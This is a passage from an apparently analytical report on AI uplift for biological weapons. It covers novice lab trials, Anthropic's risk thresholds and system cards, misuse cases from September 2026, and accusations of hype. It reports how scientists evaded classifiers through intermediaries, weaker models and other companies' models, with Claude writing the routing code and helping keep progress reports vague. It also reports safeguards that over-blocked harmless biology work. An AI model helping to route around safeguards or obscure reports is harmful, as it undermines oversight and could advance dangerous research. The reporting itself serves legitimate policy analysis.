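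Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% a possible maximum, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench too. Those who chose correctly may have been more able. The figure still allows a rough estimate of the effect of better advice. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control group. Perfect advice on this one decision might therefore have turned a slight disadvantage into an uplift of about 1.8×, which is substantial but well short of the effect on screen.

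In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the old models with newer ones. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence is good for the choice of DNA, where an answer is right or wrong, but much weaker on whether novices would carry out the next steps properly.

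### How much protection inexperience gives

A week earlier, SecureBio scientists had made a broader case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean two very different things. One is basic techniques, which take days or weeks to learn and which hundreds of thousands of people, including high-school students, have learned. The other is expert judgement, which takes years to develop and includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think the simplest routes to causing harm don't require it, so they consider a lack of laboratory experience a poor defence.

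The cell culture results support them on basic technique. Their claim about the simplest routes is harder to assess, and the low success rates in the later tasks are a reason to doubt it. Fewer than one in five novices in either group completed the virus production task, even with a harmless virus and the right laboratory equipment.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the strongest case for the other side. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, uses a Soviet anthrax weapon as its main example. The factory in Kazakhstan meant to produce it had detailed written instructions and samples, but needed five years to succeed. Scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon had to work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to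 local conditions took another three years of experiments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams and disappears when they break up, so no individual could get all of it from a chatbot.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that novices can't tell when an AI model is wrong, and the notebooks from Active Site's trial support this. The Soviet comparison is weaker as a reply to Kaplan. That factory had to produce a weapon in large amounts, and anthrax rarely spreads between people. Someone trying to start a pandemic would need far less of a virus that spreads by itself, though they would still have to make it correctly the first time or recognise that they hadn't.

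Better models should reduce the damage done by wrong advice, but they won't necessarily give a novice the judgement to adapt a procedure that fails because of local conditions. A second trial could help separate the effects of these two obstacles. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reported that Active Site had scheduled one for later that year. In the same article, Joe Torres, a senior author of the first trial, said that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences.

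## Later Claude models, reported misuse and the charge of exaggeration

Kaplan left open whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic does not appear to have published an answer. It kept the safeguards on and gave the same protection to later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The closest thing to a verdict on Kaplan's remark came in September 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's report on people who had abused its models. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 tests "clearly showed" Opus 4 to be well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. But Kaplan was worried about novices. In the same passage, Anthropic explained that Opus 4's safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and it left open whether novices could have done so without them.

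### New names for the thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and stopped using AI Safety Levels as names for danger thresholds. It kept "ASL-3" only as the name of a set of safeguards. The threshold for novices is now called CB-1. It covers known chemical and biological weapons and is worded much like the old one. CB-2 covers new weapons, which in the early 2026 version meant weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". An amateur trying to make something like COVID would therefore fall under CB-1.

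Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was the first model with a system card under the new policy. Anthropic wrote in the card that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, and applied strong safeguards anyway. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 abilities. Sixteen months after the interview, Anthropic still could not be sure whether its models, now much stronger, could give novices this kind of help.

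Anthropic also had less reason to find out, because its new policy allows it to spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Both trials it ran with human participants on Mythos Preview used biologists with doctorates. These choices are sensible for a company deciding what to protect next, but they do little to settle what Kaplan said about novices.

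### How much the newer models help biologists

In one of the two trials, biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for making a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures. Procedures written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best had two. Anthropic had decided beforehand to consider an average below 1.8 notable. The model working by itself did about as well as the people using it, with an average of 4.0.

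Those who used the internet alone did significantly worse, but accounts of the scores differ. One gives averages of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, which would be an uplift of about 1.7×. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group. The discrepancy may arise because the card covers two control groups from different trials.

The groups were also small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. In the same comparison, biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days instead of three. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported an uplift of 1.97× for biologists. These figures aren't comparable with the 2.53× for Opus 4, because the task and participants differed.

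In the second trial, ten biologists planned a catastrophic attack with the model's help. The graders found no plan that both owed a lot to the model and was likely to succeed. Separately, more than a dozen specialists probed Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The specialists complained that the model tended to propose complicated methods over simple ones and sounded equally confident about established steps and speculation.

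Tests without human participants gave more worrying results. Mythos Preview passed the 0.8 mark on both long virology tasks, with scores of 0.81 and 0.94, whereas Opus 4 had passed it on only one.

Over the following months, Anthropic became less confident that its models fell below CB-2. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without strict safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons) even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. It had made the same kind of decision about Opus 4 a year earlier. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*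 takes the 2026 decision as evidence that companies now make many of their real decisions in a grey area, and proposes extra warning levels.

The CB-2 threshold changed too. It originally applied to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, and Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview card that this already described many models if read literally. By August 2026 it had rewritten the threshold so that a model crosses it only if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic did not hide the change, since it had said in April that it would probably revise the wording, but the new threshold is clearly harder to cross than the old one read literally.

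Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it. The biology experts again gave a median rating of 2, and those who had tested both models thought 5.1 was no more helpful than Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic had raised its rating of the remaining risk from known weapons, with safeguards in place, from "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview to "low, but still not negligible".

The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which means that much of the time was saved on work that probably would not have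 succeeded. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have crossed it, and doubts that such exercises would give warning before a model crossed it.

### The five cases of September 2026

Capability tests can't show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse ranging from espionage to dating scams. It includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. All the people involved were working scientists who used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, mostly through intermediaries or services that disguised their location.

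The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more harmful. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, banned the accounts it could connect to the platform, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform then began using other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude had written most of the code for this, and it went on to help edit papers from the virus project.

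The second case is the closest to Kaplan's "a more dangerous version of the flu". A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage, but Anthropic thought the research group probably had samples of the virus. The classifiers blocked the work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited help, most of it clerical. This estimate gives some support to the decision to release Sonnet 4 with weaker safeguards, although Anthropic made both the estimate and the decision.

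In the other three cases, the classifiers did little or nothing. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The work aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One of them asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Anthropic wrote that its classifiers had let this work through by design, because it had built them to keep novices away from known weapons. It banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, a rule that applies whether or not the research is dangerous.

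Anthropic could not establish what any of these people intended, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It described the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists were evading its controls to do dual-use research, not as evidence of an imminent threat. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check its suspicions.

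Anthropic had alleged only that the research could support biological weapons, but some of the coverage was much less careful. Leong (2026) put the strongest claim in the headline, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described five case studies of models "being used to develop biological weapons", and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported much the same. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept to Anthropic's narrower claim. But "blocked" is misleading, because in most of the cases Claude gave help before Anthropic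 banned the accounts.

### Whether experts or novices matter more

None of these scientists resembles the "novice terrorist" Kaplan described. Experts may be the more serious concern, because they already have the laboratories, materials and practical skill that novices lack. A virologist may save months by using advice that is useless to someone who can't keep cells alive. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial gained no clear benefit from AI, while specialists have repeatedly told Anthropic that its newer models save them time. Experts are also better able to notice when a model is wrong.

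But the most capable experts may need the help least. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, specialists could consistently put together largely feasible attack scenarios, but biologists without that background could not, even with the model. The people whom AI could make most dangerous may therefore be those with years of laboratory training but no experience of weapons. Neither Kaplan's remark nor the tests of Opus 4 covered this group.

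The main argument for worrying about novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skills of an expert and 10 million have a science degree, and that the same tiny fraction of each group wants to start a pandemic. There would be a thousand would-be attackers among the graduates for every one among the experts. The experts would still be the greater danger if each were more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as a novice, which could easily be true while novices have almost no chance. It would stop being true if AI raised the novices' chances even to a poor level.

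Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the subjects they knew least about, which would favour novices. One of these specialists suspected that it only seemed to, since people are worse at spotting mistakes in subjects they don't know.

The two dangers also call for different protection. A classifier can recognise a request for help with a known weapon, whoever makes it, but it can't tell whether a competent virologist is working on a vaccine or a weapon, because the questions may be identical. Anthropic concluded from the cases that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which anyone can use Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Andrew Weber, a former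 US assistant secretary of defence quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, also wanted to limit such tools to trusted researchers. His reason was that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons, so he was thinking of state scientists rather than lone amateurs.

### The charge of fear-mongering

Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI for its own benefit, but the best-known accusations were not about Kaplan's remark. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting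 start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admitted he was afraid of AI systems that their makers don't fully understand.

A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in response to Anthropic's report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, complaints of hype were largely about the model's hacking ability.

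On 5 September 2025, before Sacks's post, Anthropic had addressed the suspicion as it applies to biology. It denied being alarmist, described the risk as low probability and high impact, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was. This is close to what Kaplan had told TIME. On 21 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks's attack by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it doesn't address whether the warnings are exaggerated.

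Anthropic has commercial reasons to describe its models as dangerous, because dangerous abilities are also impressive. The company cites Mythos 5.2's strength in biology as a reason to restrict it, while the product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, advertises it as the company's most capable model for life sciences research. The misuse report came out while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as WDBO noted.

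Other evidence fits the charge less well. Strict safeguards annoy paying customers, and in August 2026 Anthropic reduced Fable 5's blocking of biology requests by about 85% because the model had been stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that virology and toxicology remained off limits. The misuse report also contains admissions that make poor advertising, such as the return of a banned operator within days. Anthropic almost certainly helped to pay for Active Site's trial, whose results made Anthropic's warnings look less urgent.

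A company can profit from a warning and still be right about the danger, so its motives can't settle whether it is exaggerating. Independent testing could provide better evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, calls for independent assessments of the risk. Anthropic already brings in outside experts, but it decides which of their findings to publish and whether a model has crossed a threshold.
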